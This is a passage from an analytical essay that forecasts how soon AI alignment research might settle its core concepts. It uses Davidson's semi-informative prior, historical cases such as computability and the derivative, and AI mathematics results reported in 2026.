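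The other combinations are less sensible as compromises than they can look. For example, a median of 13 years and a start in 1960 give 11%, about halfway between the extremes, but this combination treats Wiener's warning as an explicit question when nothing similar counts as one in the historical cases. It also requires alignment to be unusually slow, because under a constant hazard with a median of 13 years, only about 3% of concepts would still be incomplete after 66 years.

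The end dates have to match as well. The 21% is the chance that someone publishes a lasting definition, while the 3.7% is the chance that the field generally uses the concepts and their scope has stopped changing. We can separate the effect of the start date from that of the end date by using the medians for the other pairs of rules, 25.5 and 168 years.

- From late start to late end, Davidson's prior gives 17%, counting from 2001.
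- From early start to early end, it gives 4.1%, counting from 1960.

Changing the end rule moves the forecast from 21% to 17% under one start rule and from 4.1% to 3.7% under the other, so almost all of the gap comes from the choice of start rule.

Davidson's definition of a start date may help us choose. He counts from the time before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of later success. Few people worked on alignment between 1960 and 2001, so their failure to complete its concepts is weak evidence. He also shows how to give early years less weight instead of leaving them out. If each of those 41 years counts as a tenth of a year, *n* is 29 instead of 66, and the chance calculated with a median of 13 years is 20% instead of 11%. To be consistent, we would have to give less weight to the quiet centuries after Leibniz and Hume in the same way, which would lower the long median.

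### Whether anyone has asked the question

We can divide each historical case into two periods, one from the first precursor to the first explicit question and one from that question to the first lasting definition. The median length is 124 years for the first period and 13 for the second. These don't add up to the median of 168 years for the whole span because the median of a sum is usually not the sum of the medians. In every case, more than half of the time before the definition came before the question, though only slightly more than half for the derivative.

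Much of the difference between the long and short forecasts therefore depends on whether anyone has explicitly stated alignment's central question. If someone has, we are in the part that usually takes 13 years, and a constant hazard gives a 41% chance of a definition within ten years. If no one has, a constant hazard for each part gives about a 5% chance that someone states the question within ten years and a 1.2% chance that someone also answers it in that time.

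Most people will be unsure whether the question has been stated. Someone who gives it a 50% chance should forecast the average of 41% and 1.2%, or 21%. A 20% chance gives a forecast of 9%, and an 80% chance gives 33%. Each ten-point increase in the chance that the question has been stated adds about four points to the forecast. It is better to argue about that chance than about whether alignment began in 1960 or 2001, because people can at least compare the questions researchers have proposed.

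Forecasting in two steps has a precedent. MIRI's 2013 announcement *New Paper* describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who predicted when people would have a clear idea of how much progress toward AGI was still needed, or when AI would "start taxiing to the runway", rather than when AGI would arrive. An explicit question is less informative than such a clear idea because it shows what is missing but not how long it will take to find, as the 89 years between Berkeley and Cauchy illustrate.

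Davidson also tried models in which research must complete several steps in order. In the early years they gave much lower chances than his simple formula, but after a few decades the annual chances agreed to within a factor of two. By then the models allow for the possibility that only one step is left. This agreement is reassuring for a forecaster who has no idea how many steps remain, but someone with good reason to think the question is still missing should forecast much less than 21%.

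### Recognizing the right question

The obvious objection to this division is that people can recognize the right question only after someone has answered it. In 1930, for example, nobody could have known which of Hilbert's questions was the right one.

This objection is serious, and it applies to the past cases too. Historians know the answer, so they can choose the question that fits it most closely, which will often be a late one. The 13-year median is therefore probably too short for someone who doesn't yet know the answer. If we use the earlier of the rival dates for the question in each case, such as 1869 for correlation and 1917 for computability, the median rises to 19 years. Assuming a constant hazard, the chance of an answer in the next ten years then falls from 41% to 31%.

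The 41% also depends on whether the question is a good one. Chemists who asked how much caloric weighs could have made the same calculation, even though caloric does not exist. A forecaster can allow for this by being less confident that the right question exists, but the six cases can't show how much less confident to be, because none of them involves a failed question.

However, people can sometimes see that a concept is missing before they know how to supply it. Lagrange set his prize question 39 years before Cauchy answered it, and von Neumann knew that he had no way of proving a negative answer to the decision problem. In alignment, a similar sign would be researchers with different approaches repeatedly getting stuck on the same undefined term. Shah's complaint about intuitive words such as "optimization" is some evidence of this, though we can't tell from it which of those words needs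 defining.

### Calendar years or research effort

The forecasts so far give a year in the 1690s, when a handful of people worried about infinitesimals, the same weight as a year in the 2020s, when a whole industry works on AI. Davidson instead defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done to date, so a field that grows faster than usual gets more trials per year. He estimated that AI research was growing by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, which raised his central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

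If alignment research grows two and a half times as fast as research on the historical concepts did, both *n* and *h* are two and a half times as large. The forecast from Davidson's prior then rises from 3.7% to 6.5% with the median of 196 years and a start in 1960, and from 21% to 25% with the median of 13 years and a start in 2001. The second forecast rises proportionally less because past failures also count for more, which has a larger effect when *M* is small.

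Counting total person-years changes the forecast much more. If each historical concept took 20 people, the medians of 13 and 196 years become 260 and 3,920 person-years. The post that compared alignment to the Apollo programme gave a middle estimate of 10,000 person-years of alignment work since 2001. If people do another 10,000 in the next ten years, Davidson's prior gives 49% with the short median and 42% with the long one. The choice of historical dates then makes little difference, because alignment has already had far more work than any of the past cases.

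But most of that work went into training and testing models, not into forming concepts. If only 2% of it counts, the two forecasts are 30% and 4.6%, almost as far apart as when we measured in calendar years. So using person-years leaves the dispute over dates unsettled and adds another about whose work counts. We have no good way to settle that one for people like Fermat or Galton, who worked on many things at once.

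AI makes both units less reliable. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated how long people would need to turn OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow into a computer-checkable form. He used a rule of thumb of 40 hours for a textbook page and assumed that a page of research takes 20 times as long, which gives 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. If AI systems could do the same for concept formation, ten calendar years might contain the equivalent of centuries of human effort, and all the forecasts in the table would be far too low.

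### What the AI proofs of 2026 show

AI Impacts last updated its list of conjectures in 2020, before AI systems could do much mathematics, so its half-life of 117 years is out of date. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind reported that its AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. At the old rate, solving nine of 353 problems would have taken more than four years. The comparison is rough because many Erdős problems are less famous than the conjectures on Wikipedia. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a result that Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called "an incredible accomplishment".

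In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) notes that the conjecture can be stated fairly compactly. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

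In all these cases, people had stated the problem before the AI started work. Erdős sometimes worded his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before putting it on his website. The DeepMind team then used only problems that were already available in formal logic. Nobody could have stated the decision problem in formal logic in 1928, because "procedure" had no precise definition. The proofs therefore show that AI can answer exact questions very quickly, but they are weak evidence of how quickly it can form the concepts needed to ask them.

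A proof can also settle a question without giving people a concept they can use. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the Riemann proof for human readers and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. The code may contain new concepts, but the early end rule requires a definition that people teach, so those concepts would count only once someone had extracted them.

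None of this shows that AI is bad at forming concepts. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about arranging points on a plane, used tools from a distant branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. The tools already existed, but applying them here took more than routine calculation.

If AI only speeds up answering exactly stated questions, the forecast depends even more on whether alignment's question has been stated exactly. Suppose AI systems could answer any such question within months. Someone who gave a 50% chance that the question already exists in a usable form should then raise the ten-year forecast from 21% to a little over 50%. Someone who was sure that it doesn't exist should raise it only from 1.2% to about 5%, because finding the question would still take as long as before.
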